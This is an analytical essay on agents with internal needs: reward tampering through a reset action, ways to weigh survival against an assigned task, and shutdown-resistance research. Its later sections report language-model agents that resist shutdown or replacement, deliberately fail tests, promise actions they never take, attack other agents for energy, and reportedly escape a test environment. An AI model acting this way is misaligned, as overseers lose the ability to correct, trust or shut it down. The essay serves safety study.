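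A limit on reward doesn't necessarily limit effort. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a box might go to great lengths to keep anyone from removing one. Pihlakas recommends giving the agent several needs, which reduces this risk because too much effort on one leaves the others unmet.

Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds to test whether agents can balance such needs. When more food was always better, the learning algorithm DQN scored about 19.9, as much as a set of handwritten rules. When the agent also lost points for having too little or too much food, DQN scored about −91, the same as an agent acting at random, while the handwritten rules scored 8.2. The layout changed between episodes in both tests. With a fixed layout, DQN's best version improved to about −73 on the second test, still very poor. So a bounded goal can be much harder to learn than an unbounded one.

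Pihlakas also says that specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, "should not be possible" in these worlds because of how the scoring combines several needs. The scoring may prevent gaming by trading one need against another, but the tests don't examine agents that can change the readings used to calculate the score.

### An agent that can reset its needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) directly tested whether internal norms are harder to game, using two small grid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The reward for success fell from almost 1 for a quick finish to 0.1 at the time limit, and failure earned nothing.

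The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick up the key and to open the door. Each started at 0.5 and grew slightly at every step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view reduced the first need by 0.1, and picking up the key or opening the door reduced the corresponding need to zero. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the reward was the fall in a drive. The drive here was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at $3\times0.5^2=0.75$.

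One of the agent's seven actions normally did nothing. In some experiments, Metoyer made this action set all three needs to zero, which gave the agent a reward equal to its whole current drive in one step. The reward formula stayed the same, but the agent could now change the formula's inputs.

The learner was PPO, the standard algorithm also used in EVAAA. PPO often rescales its learning signal within each small batch of experience, a step called advantage normalisation. Metoyer ran DoorKey both with and without this step. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in the last tenth of training.

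| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, agents solved 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it.

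The resettable signal was also worse than no signal. In DoorKey with normalisation on and slowly growing needs, agents that learned from the task reward alone solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but adding the reset as well lowered it to 1. In KeyCorridor, agents solved all 20 runs with the task reward alone and none with resettable needs.

Metoyer then penalized the agent for each reset in the DoorKey setting. A penalty of 0.01 raised the number of solved runs only from 1 to 3 out of 20, but penalties of 0.1 and 1 each restored success in every run. At 0.1, the agents learned more slowly than agents with no reset action, and in 7 of the runs they still reset at least once per episode on average.

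### Why this was a failure of learning

The agent here abandoned its task for an easier source of reward that gave less than solving the task would, so the usual explanation, that the easier source gives more, doesn't apply. As with any reward for reducing a drive, the total relief in an episode can't exceed the starting drive, and resetting doesn't change this. An agent that doesn't solve the task therefore gets at most 0.75, however often it resets.

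An agent that resets and then solves the task receives about twice as much reward as one that only resets. A typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps to solve. An agent that resets on its first step and then goes straight to the goal receives 0.75 for the reset and about 0.82 for the task, after discounting, minus a small amount for the needs that grow back on the way.

Metoyer calculated the returns from solving 200 layouts of each task. At the growth rates used with the reset action, the best solving path found for each layout earned at least 1.46, with one or two resets. The trained DoorKey agents that had the reset action earned about 0.7.

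Metoyer trained agents at DoorKey's fastest growth rate only without the reset. At that rate, going straight to the goal earned no more than 0.75 on 35 layouts, but reaching the goal after dropping the key and picking it up again once earned more than 0.75 on every layout.

The agents with the reset kept choosing almost at random rather than simply becoming addicted to it. When their needs grew slowly, they used the reset on 6% or 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing equally among seven actions. When their needs grew faster, they used it on 19% or 27%. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, usually early in training, but only 7 of the 77 runs where it later failed showed signs that it had begun to learn the task.

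Metoyer suggests an explanation but does not test it. An agent acting at random would reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which would keep its needs low and earn it most of the available relief. It would rarely reach the goal. The frequent rewards for relief might then outweigh the occasional reward for success, so that the agent mainly learns when to reset.

Skalse and colleagues' definition helps explain how this can happen even though the best policy solves the task. An agent that keeps resetting and never reaches the goal earns more reward than one that reaches it in one episode out of ten but otherwise stands still while its needs grow. The second agent is nevertheless better from the designer's point of view. A learner that improves gradually has to choose between mediocre policies like these long before it finds the best one, so showing that the best policy is safe is not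 enough.

These results come from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, with few variations in its settings. Metoyer did the layout calculations after the experiments, and they assume an agent that can see the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch. The results did not support nine of the 23 hypotheses Metoyer made in advance, including the prediction that a penalty of 0.1 would be too small to restore the task. The collapse was large and occurred in both tasks, but it may not occur with a learner that explores differently.

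Metoyer also found some evidence for bounded rewards. Without the reset action or normalisation, DoorKey agents with bounded needs didn't farm in any of 40 runs. Agents that received a fixed bonus for every event farmed in all 20 runs, picking up the key about 297 times per episode.

With normalisation on, however, some agents with bounded needs farmed by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. None did so when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. At the fastest growth rate Metoyer tested, agents that farmed kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, so their total reward from the needs was negative. Farming didn't persist in KeyCorridor.

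### Can a search find a safer reward?

Metoyer chose these needs by hand, so a search might find a version that is harder to exploit. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) compared 240 candidate rewards based on four general events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. For each event, the search could adjust how much the need mattered, how much the event relieved it, and how quickly it grew back.

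The main reward from this search helped agents learn both tasks used in the search. On a third task, agents did better with this reward than with the task reward alone, but they met the standard for solving the task in only 4 of 20 runs.

The search gave no protection against the reset. In new DoorKey runs, agents with the searched reward solved the task in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and 4 of 20 with it. Their average success rate over all of training fell from 83% to 14%. Agents that learned from the task reward alone averaged 29%. The reset had not been available during the search, so the search couldn't favour rewards that resisted it. Standards that evolve in a population have the same weakness. They can serve animals well in the conditions in which they evolved, but fail when something new, such as a refined drug, produces the signal without the benefit.

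### Would real stakes help?

In Metoyer's tasks, resetting a need satisfied it, because the need was only a number. But if a robot resets its hunger reading, its battery keeps draining. A norm based on survival can't be gamed in the sense that a false reading doesn't feed a starving agent. However, an agent learns from signals, and it can fail by its own standard without learning from the failure.

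Kiefer also points out that an agent's coming destruction affects its motivation only if the agent associates it with a large penalty or a low reward. Suppose a robot gets 0.25 more reward now by resetting its hunger reading than by looking for food, but will run out of power as a result. If the battery lasts 100 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, a penalty for running out of power counts for about 37% of its size, so a penalty of 0.7 is enough to make resetting a bad choice. If the battery lasts 500 steps, the penalty counts for less than 1% of its size and would have to be about 38.

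A robot can't learn from even a large penalty if it shuts down permanently the first time its battery runs out. A false hunger reading stuck at zero also removes the warning the robot would normally get as its battery ran down. In EVAAA, agents that couldn't sense their essential variables failed to learn, and this robot is in much the same position.

The damage would therefore have to affect something else that the agent can sense while there is still time to recover. Weakening a hungry agent's movements, as Belikov proposes, could do this, because the agent would notice that its actions no longer worked as well. But if the damage also impaired the agent's ability to learn, as in Man and colleagues' vulnerable network, recovery might be harder. The size of the effect may matter too, since in Metoyer's experiments a penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough and 0.01 was not. Those penalties were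 immediate, and the experiments don't show whether delayed damage would work as well.

An agent that plans ahead could avoid the problem without being harmed first. It would have to predict the charge left in its battery and judge its plans by that, not by its future hunger reading. It would then gain nothing by resetting the reading. But to learn that the reading can differ from the actual charge, it would need evidence about the battery that didn't come from the reading.

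Selection could also make this kind of tampering rarer in a population, but only if agents can tamper during selection and tampering kills them before they reproduce.

People have all of these protections to some degree, since they feel pain, can foresee harm and have a long evolutionary history, but they can still become addicted. Limiting the agent's access to the signal may protect it better, and the textbook account places the reward outside the agent for this reason. If a designer can enforce that boundary, it protects a count of cans as well as it protects a measure of hunger.

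## Balancing the agent's needs against its assigned task

Even if an agent can't tamper with the readings of its needs, its designer has to decide how much those needs count. People usually build robots to do a job, and the job uses up charge and wears out joints. The designer can trade the needs off against the task, set a limit on risk that no task reward can override, or value survival only for the future work it makes possible.

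Suppose a robot has to make a delivery on a low battery. The customer pays $P$ for the parcel whether or not the robot gets home. If the robot leaves now, it has a 20% chance of running out of power on the way back. If it recharges first, the chance falls to 1%, but the delay reduces the payment by 30%.

### Putting a price on stranding

The simplest design subtracts a cost for unmet needs from the task reward. With a penalty of 20 for stranding, the two choices are worth:

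| | $P=10$ | $P=30$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave now: $P-0.2\times20$ | 6 | 26 |
| Recharge first: $0.7P-0.01\times20$ | 6.8 | 20.8 |

The robot recharges before the small delivery but leaves at once for the large one. The switch comes at a pay of about 12.7.

A weighted sum makes any two options comparable and gives the same risk the same weight everywhere. It doesn't guarantee that the robot will look after itself, because a large enough task reward outweighs any fixed penalty. To make the robot recharge before every delivery worth up to 100, the designer would need a penalty of about 158 and would have to know that no delivery will ever be worth more.

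*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that combines battery level and elapsed mission time, each with its own weight, into a single drive and adds this drive to the cost of acting. Only the battery is a bodily need. The time limit comes from the mission, but both affect the agent through the same drive.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a more general version. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition, and the framework's need variables include energy, heat, strain on the motors and the agent's own uncertainty. Each variable $v^i$ has a preferred range instead of a single set point. A function $\Phi$ measures how far the variable has strayed from its range, and a weight $\rho_i$ reflects how much that variable matters:

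$$c_H(v_t)=\sum_i \rho_i\,\Phi(v_t^i),\qquad r_t=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\, c_H(v_t)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the needs, taken together, count relative to the task. $\Phi$ can be asymmetric, so that it penalizes a temperature above the range more than one equally far below it.

Candia-Rivera suggests that task success "cannot compensate" for severe internal instability under this formula. But the formula has the same structure as the one in the delivery example, where a payment of 30 did compensate. The claim would hold if the task reward had a known maximum and the penalty exceeded it, or if $\Phi$ grew without limit near the edge of the range.

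The needs also affect how much the agent experiments. Its probability of choosing an action depends on the action's estimated value $Q$ and a "temperature" $\tau$:

$$\pi(a\mid s,v)\propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\tau(v)}\right)$$

Suppose one action has an estimated value of 2 and another 1. The agent picks the higher-valued action 88% of the time when $\tau$ is 0.5, 73% when it is 1, and 62% when it is 2. Candia-Rivera allows for two strategies as the agent's condition gets worse. A conservative agent lowers $\tau$ and favors the actions it already rates highly, while an agent in active search raises $\tau$ and tries other actions more often.

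How much an agent should explore when it has an urgent need depends on whether it already knows how to meet that need. A robot that knows where its charger is should stop experimenting when its battery runs low. But if somebody has moved the charger, a robot that stops experimenting will be left waiting in the wrong place.

### A limit that pay can't buy out

If the designer instead forbids any trip with more than a 5% risk of stranding, the robot recharges whether the reward for the delivery is 10, 30 or 10,000. The designer doesn't have to decide how many parcels a stranded robot is worth. But no fixed reward can always reproduce a cap on risk, as Hamidi and Deacon showed with their foraging animal, so the limit may have to operate outside the reward, for example as a filter on the available actions.

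If safety had strict priority, the robot would always choose the safest option and consider the task only to break ties. It would stay on the charger, which carries no risk, and never deliver anything. A 5% limit on risk avoids this because the robot gains nothing from reducing its risk further once it is below the limit.

A limit can leave the robot with no permitted action. If snow raises the risk to 6% even after recharging, the robot is not allowed to set out. It can stay at home and ask for help, but a robot caught by the snow halfway through its trip has no safe option, so the designer needs to have told it what to do.

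The limit must also specify the period it covers. A robot that recharges before every trip, with a 1% risk of getting stranded each time, has about a 63% chance of getting stranded at least once in 100 trips. If the 5% limit applies only to the average across trips, the robot can leave without recharging on 21% of its deliveries.

Candia-Rivera's framework has one module for present needs, one for predicted threats to them and one for exploration. The first is supposed to impose "hard viability constraints", but the framework combines the modules in a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1 and shift as the agent's condition changes. If present needs have a weight of 0.9 and exploration has 0.1, the agent will still choose an exploratory action whose advantage on exploration is more than nine times its disadvantage on needs. The constraint is hard only if the weight on needs reaches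 1 or a separate filter removes the dangerous actions first.

The module for predicted threats could help the robot in the snow. It adds up expected dangers over a future period and makes the agent more cautious before anything goes wrong. A robot with this module might not set out on a trip that would later leave it without a permitted way home.

Candia-Rivera presents a framework without experiments. Its main prediction is that the three modules together will outperform any one or two of them. Testing this would require comparing the full system with versions that have modules removed.

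### Survival as a discount on future reward

A stranded robot can't make any more deliveries. A designer can account for this by multiplying the value of future deliveries by the probability that the robot survives to make them, instead of choosing a penalty for getting stranded.

Suppose that ordinary deliveries pay 10, that the robot makes one at each step until it gets stranded, and that the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If it always recharges first, its expected total $V$ satisfies

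$$V = 7 + 0.9\times0.99\times V$$

which gives about 64.2. If it always leaves at once, the total is only about 35.7. Stranding therefore costs the robot $0.9\times64.2$, or about 57.8, in lost future pay, and nobody had to choose that number. If a single delivery offers 30, the robot still recharges first. It leaves at once only if the pay exceeds about 37.

The drawback is that survival is valued only for the reward it makes possible. On its last delivery before retirement, the robot will leave at once, however much it would cost to retrieve the robot. The result is also very sensitive to $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the robot needs a reward of about 37 to take the risk; when $\gamma$ is 0.99, it needs about 221.

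Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a training method for agents with many limits. At each step, they add up how far the agent has exceeded its limits, $c$, and convert the total into a continuation probability $\alpha=e^{-\lambda c}$. This scales both the reward and the discount factor:

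$$\tilde r=\alpha r,\qquad \tilde\gamma=\gamma\alpha$$

When the agent exceeds a limit, it gets less reward for what it does now and later, but it doesn't die and the simulation continues. Reducing the current reward differs from the delivery example, in which the customer pays in full even if the robot gets stranded.

In tests of the method, three simulated human bodies, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, had to learn to walk. The reward was 1 minus a measure of muscular effort, so on its own it would favour doing nothing. The limits covered walking speed, the force of the feet on the ground, the torque on the joints and the share of muscles in use.

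The limits make walking worthwhile, as a rough calculation shows. A body that stood still without effort would earn the full reward of 1 per step but miss the minimum speed by 100%. With $\lambda=0.2$, its continuation probability would be 0.82 at each step, and with $\gamma=0.99$ its total reward would be about 4.3. A body that walked within all the limits for a reward of 0.8 per step would earn a total of 80.

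Milosevic and colleagues compared the survival method with an established method that keeps adjusting the weight on effort during training. At their best, the two methods produced similarly human-like walking. On the 90-muscle body, the survival method scored 62.9% for matching human gait and the established method scored 64.6%. The survival method trained more steadily, though each result comes from only three runs.

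### When survival was the only objective

The method assumes that rewards are never negative. If a robot instead lost 2 on every trip, it would lose about 18 in total by always recharging first but only about 7 by never doing so, so it would maximize its total reward by getting stranded quickly.

Adding a constant to every reward can fix this, but it also changes the objective. Milosevic and colleagues prove that adding a constant $\kappa$ is the same as adding $\kappa$ times the probability of survival, averaged over a random time horizon. A constant would not change the best policy in a task that never ends, but here it gives the agent a reason to survive, so the objective is again a weighted sum of task and need.

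The walking reward already contains such a constant, the 1 in "1 minus effort". Milosevic and colleagues therefore asked whether an agent that ignored effort and pursued only survival would survive more. On the 22-muscle body, it did not:

| | Trained on the task reward | Trained on survival alone |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of survival | 0.691 | 0.683 |
| Task reward per step | 0.822 | 0.794 |
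| Size of violations per step | 0.082 | 0.111 |

The difference in survival is within the variation between runs. The agent trained on survival alone also used more effort and exceeded its limits by more, so it gave up some task performance without any measurable benefit.

The task reward in this comparison was mostly a reward for surviving, with a deduction for effort, so the result doesn't show that an agent will look after itself whenever a designer gives it a good task. A delivery robot's reward, for example, has no survival component. The agent trained on survival alone also survived less than the other agent, which couldn't have happened with a perfect learner, so the result partly reflects what this algorithm could learn. Milosevic and colleagues ran the comparison on one body and don't claim that either agent reached the highest survival possible.

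The method gives no hard guarantee either, because it discourages dangerous actions but doesn't forbid them. It also treats very large harms as little worse than large ones. Suppose an agent stays within its limits on 90% of runs, and its violations total 10 on each of the others. If that total rises to 1,000, the average across all runs rises from 1 to 100, but with $\lambda=0.2$ the probability of survival falls only from 0.914 to 0.900. A budget is safer for something that accumulates, such as fuel use or radiation exposure. On one driving task with a cost budget, a version of the method with fixed $\lambda$ either exceeded the budget or earned very little reward.

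### A fixed cost and a learned critic

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a proposal by LeCun, a computer scientist, to keep a machine's basic needs fixed while it learns almost everything else. The agent has a world model that predicts the results of its actions and a cost module that expresses its discomfort as a single number. Part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and covers harms such as damage to the agent and breaches of built-in rules. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent looks for the actions with the lowest expected cost, and another module, the configurator, adjusts the system for each task.

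In lecture slides from the same year, LeCun (2022) calls the intrinsic cost "immutable" and has the trainable part represent subgoals. Fixing the formula prevents the agent from changing its needs through learning, but it doesn't protect the formula's inputs, which the reset action changed in Metoyer's experiments. Since the module produces a single number, a task can still outweigh a need unless the need's cost is large enough.

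The critic can delay corrections to the robot's behavior. Suppose the delivery pays 20 and the engineers discover that stranding costs 40, not 20. Under the old penalty, leaving now is worth 16 and recharging is worth 13.8. Under the new one, leaving now is worth 12 and recharging is worth 13.6, so the robot ought to start recharging. But if it relies on a critic that learned from the old penalty, it will keep leaving at once until the critic has relearned.

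In 2022, Meta AI listed how to train the critic among the details still to be settled. Later work has developed planning more than the agent's needs. Much of it uses JEPA, LeCun's method of predicting an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every detail. According to *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), such planners typically minimize the distance between the predicted outcome and the desired one. That work trains a critic to rate plans that make progress towards a goal above plans that don't. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) uses a learned measure of distance that reflects how hard the goal is to reach, because the plain distance can lead a planner into dead ends. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that some planners add a term for the model's uncertainty to their objective.

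None of these costs represents a bodily need. If the goal is to deliver a parcel to the customer's door, the plan need not include recharging as long as the battery will last the outward trip. To ensure that the agent recharges, a designer would have to include a charged battery in the goal.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, observe that well-specified rewards are rarely available in natural settings. They propose a controller that uses signals generated inside the agent to switch between learning by watching and learning by acting. A process modelled on evolution would tune the controller and the agent's starting state, leaving less for a designer to hard-wire. The proposal is more about how the agent learns than about how it should weigh its own needs, such as charging its battery, against an assigned task, such as delivering a parcel.

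LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He still emphasizes design. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what people asked and that the barriers around them were "leaky and horribly designed". Likewise, a limit on battery risk protects the robot only if the software enforces it.

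### Choosing a design for an open-ended environment

The designs differ most in situations that their designer didn't plan for. This table applies them to the delivery robot, assuming that ordinary deliveries pay 10:

| Situation | Penalty of 20 | 5% limit per trip | Survival discount, $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery | Recharge | Recharge | Recharge |
| One delivery pays 30 | Leave now | Recharge | Recharge |
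| One delivery pays 50 | Leave now | Recharge | Leave now |
| Last delivery before retirement | Recharge | Recharge | Leave now |
| Snow raises the risks to 40% and 6% | Recharge | Neither allowed | Recharge |

A weighted sum takes the most work to specify when tasks keep changing, because every need must be weighed in the same units as every task. If someone starts recording pay in cents instead of dollars, an ordinary delivery earns 1,000 and the penalty of 20 no longer matters. A limit stays in its own units, and Milosevic and colleagues point out that a limit in newton-metres of torque is easier to interpret than an abstract weight. They still had to search extensively for good limits, and different bodies needed different ones. A survival discount needs no penalty for stranding, but it needs a good estimate of how each action affects survival and of what the future is worth.

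Flexibility is useful if the unexpected task is important. A robot carrying urgent medicine should perhaps accept a 20% risk of stranding, and only a limit rules this out however much the delivery is worth. But flexibility also makes the agent vulnerable to mistakes in the task reward. If a software error sets the reward for an ordinary parcel to 1,000, a robot with either of the other designs will needlessly risk stranding to deliver it.

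Limits can also make an agent too cautious to learn. Suppose a robot in a new city may travel only once it is 95% confident that the risk of stranding is below 5%. It would need 59 successful trips in a row to reach that confidence, but it isn't allowed to make any until it does. Somebody would have to supervise the early trips or supply data from elsewhere. Candia-Rivera lists excessive avoidance and indecision among the possible failures of the module for predicted threats. One remedy is to let the limit vary with the surroundings. Lee and colleagues describe earlier robots with artificial hormones that made them tolerate a larger energy deficit where energy was plentiful.

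Protecting a need from the task can also keep the agent from discovering that it has misjudged the need. Suppose the battery gauge reads too low, so the robot estimates a 20% risk in leaving now when the true risk is 2%. With a penalty of 20, the robot wastes time recharging before small deliveries but leaves at once for large ones, and those trips give it evidence that its estimate is too high. With a 5% limit on risk, it gives up 30% of its pay on every delivery and never makes the trips that would reveal the error, so an engineer has to notice the lost pay and correct the gauge.

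## Whether agents that value survival can stay under human control

A robot that refuses risky deliveries costs its owner some income, but the owner can still switch it off. The main safety objection to giving machines a norm of survival is that they might also resist being switched off. If continuing is good in itself for an agent, then shutdown, replacement or retraining is bad for it whenever it happens, and an agent that can plan has a reason to prevent it.

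### Survival as a means and as an end

Many researchers expect even agents that have no norm of survival to resist being turned off. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. It can't play once it is turned off, so by its own standard it should stop anyone who tries to do so. The abstract of his earlier paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), describes such tendencies as present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the idea into instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means, such as staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals.

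A norm of survival still makes a difference, which is clearest when a task comes to an end. Suppose an agent earns 10 for a task that it finishes at step 5. A second agent earns the same 10, plus 1 for every step that it is running. Their totals depend on when the operator switches them off:

| | Off at step 3 | Off at step 6 | Off at step 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only the task | 0 | 10 | 10 |
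| Also values each step | 2 | 15 | 110 |

At step 6 the task-only agent has nothing left to gain, so it loses nothing if it is shut down. The other agent loses 95 compared with running to step 100, and it would also lose something if it were shut down at any other time.

The task-only agent isn't always safe. If it is shut down at step 3, it loses the full reward of 10. Even at step 6, if it sees a 5% chance that it did the task wrongly and could still fix it, a shutdown lowers its expected reward by 0.5. Omohundro's chess robot always has more games to play, so it would lose something by being shut down at any point.

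Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that instrumental convergence proves less than people often think. An agent may have many goals, and staying in operation might help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. The argument doesn't establish how the agent would weigh the two. A norm of survival partly fills this gap by making continued operation one of the agent's goals, but it leaves open how much weight that goal has.

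An agent can also have needs without valuing survival. When a homeostatic agent is at its set point, it has no relief to gain, so it loses nothing by being shut down unless its designer has added a penalty for dying. A hungry agent would lose the relief it was about to get. Bounded needs may therefore be a partial safeguard, but designers who want their agents to stay alive have a reason to add the penalty, which would remove that safeguard.

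### Stopping on request

An agent might value survival in general and still prefer to stop when someone asks. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something foul on a walk. The dog wants to eat it, but drops it when asked.

This preference is hard to build out of rewards. Suppose an agent values each further step at 1 and has a discount factor of 0.9, so that continuing indefinitely is worth 10. If the designer offers a reward of 8 for stopping on request, the agent refuses. If the reward is 12, the agent stops, but it also gains from the request and so has a reason to provoke one, perhaps by misbehaving. It is indifferent only if the reward is exactly 10. The designer could instead impose a penalty of 20 for refusing. The agent would then obey, but a request would leave it 10 worse off, so it would have a reason to keep people from asking, for instance by hiding its mistakes.

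Thorstad discusses a general theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its off button will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards. A designer could penalise tampering but would have to define it, which is difficult because hiding a mistake can look much like failing to mention one.

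Thorstad also argues that the existing technical solutions make agents perform considerably worse. Whether they are worth using despite this depends on how likely agents are to resist.

### Language-model agents short of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used language models to control agents on a 30 × 30 grid. They based the simulation on Sugarscape, a classic model in which agents compete for food. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and each piece of food provided 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what it had. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

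In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. These percentages come from few trials. The published averages fit six trials per model, which would make 83% five out of six.

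Another test set survival against an assigned task. The agents had 20 steps to fetch treasure from the north, either by a safe route or through a poison zone that the instructions described as deadly. The table gives the share of trials in which each model carried out the task:

| Model | Safe route | Through poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
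| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put self-preservation above the task of collecting treasure. But an agent that cared only about the treasure might also have avoided the poison if it expected to die before reaching the treasure. Even the models that complied every time got only about half as far north on the poisoned route as they did on the safe one.

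The attacks are better evidence, because the attacker had no task to protect. But when Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They suggest that GPT-4o's drop may reflect a real survival instinct, since the model behaved differently when it took the situation for a game. GPT-4o could equally have been continuing whichever kind of story the prompt set up.

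### Imitation, usefulness or a norm of survival?

A language model might protect itself because it has learned from human writing how someone in danger behaves, because it needs to keep running to finish a job, or because its own continuation counts as good for it, whatever else it achieves. These explanations call for different remedies, so researchers have tried to tell them apart.

Masumori and Ikegami favour an explanation based on learning from text, since people who write about decisions constantly reason about how to survive. Anagnou and Salge (2026) develop this idea in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. They say that language models are "not creatures of need" but can inherit an emulated stake, a learned tendency to act as though something mattered. Death probably has bad associations in the training text, so the models predict actions that avoid it. Developers can also train such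 a tendency deliberately. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), models trained on example answers that defended their continued operation also argued against shutdown in new conversations.

Other experiments suggest that models resist shutdown in order to finish a task. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less in two of them but left it at 72% in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models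 learned that the shutdown was meant to erase them and install a more capable system, which is the opposite of what a norm of survival would predict. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that agents seldom broke rules to gain an advantage. They did so more often when the shortcut was more useful for the task, and its usefulness had a larger effect than raising the stakes or mentioning the agent's existence.

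*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the latest large study, also found that agents showed some concern for their own fate. It tested 15 models in conversations where a simulated person left the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to report its own fault or hand its work to a replacement. Agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in about a quarter of the episodes, though the rate ranged from 4% to 64% between models. Their statements were a poor guide to their actions, since in 35% of the self-preservation cases the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did.

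Zhang and colleagues then replaced the threat of permanent deletion with a restricted mode. The share of episodes in which agents protected themselves and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. In another comparison, agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes if a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% if nothing depended on the score. But agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool as when it would remove the agent.

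These comparisons separate concern for the task from concern for the agent's fate. They don't show whether the concern is more than imitation, because an agent playing a character who fears deletion would also show less concern when deletion was ruled out. Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing models before and after fine-tuning, the later training that shapes their behaviour, to find where a tendency came from. An agent that only imitates concern for its fate can still be hard to control, since it may block a shutdown while playing the character.

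Some tests for self-preservation may instead measure a model's tendency to argue for its assigned role. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on software-upgrade scenarios, assigning each model the role of the system in use and then that of its proposed successor. A model counted as biased if it recommended keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second. Most models did this in more than 40% of scenarios, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%. A model that always argued for its assigned role would score 100% even if it placed no value on survival. The bias shrank when models reasoned for longer, and when the prompt presented the successor as a continuation of the same system.

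Models also encounter shutdowns in ordinary work. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an OpenAI model working as a researcher's assistant read that an update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself but dropped the idea. It left handover notes, warned the researcher, asked for a missing access key, and then moved itself to the new environment. An OpenAI safety researcher said this was not misalignment, but that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

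### Selection and domestication

Even if today's models only imitate a concern for survival, competition could give later ones a stronger tendency to preserve themselves. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection as companies compete. In his view, systems that are good at getting themselves kept and copied will spread, whatever their makers intended, and will develop the selfish traits of evolved animals. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), takes this argument more seriously than instrumental convergence, because natural selection is known to produce selfish creatures and works as well in software as in living things.

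But Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development is much more like domestication. Developers can see ahead and choose which systems to copy, so they can select for obedience and against aggression. The more an intelligent selector directs the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. In a Foresight Institute talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry draws a comparison with dogs, which people have bred to be friendly. He expects this to hold even when developers compete fiercely.

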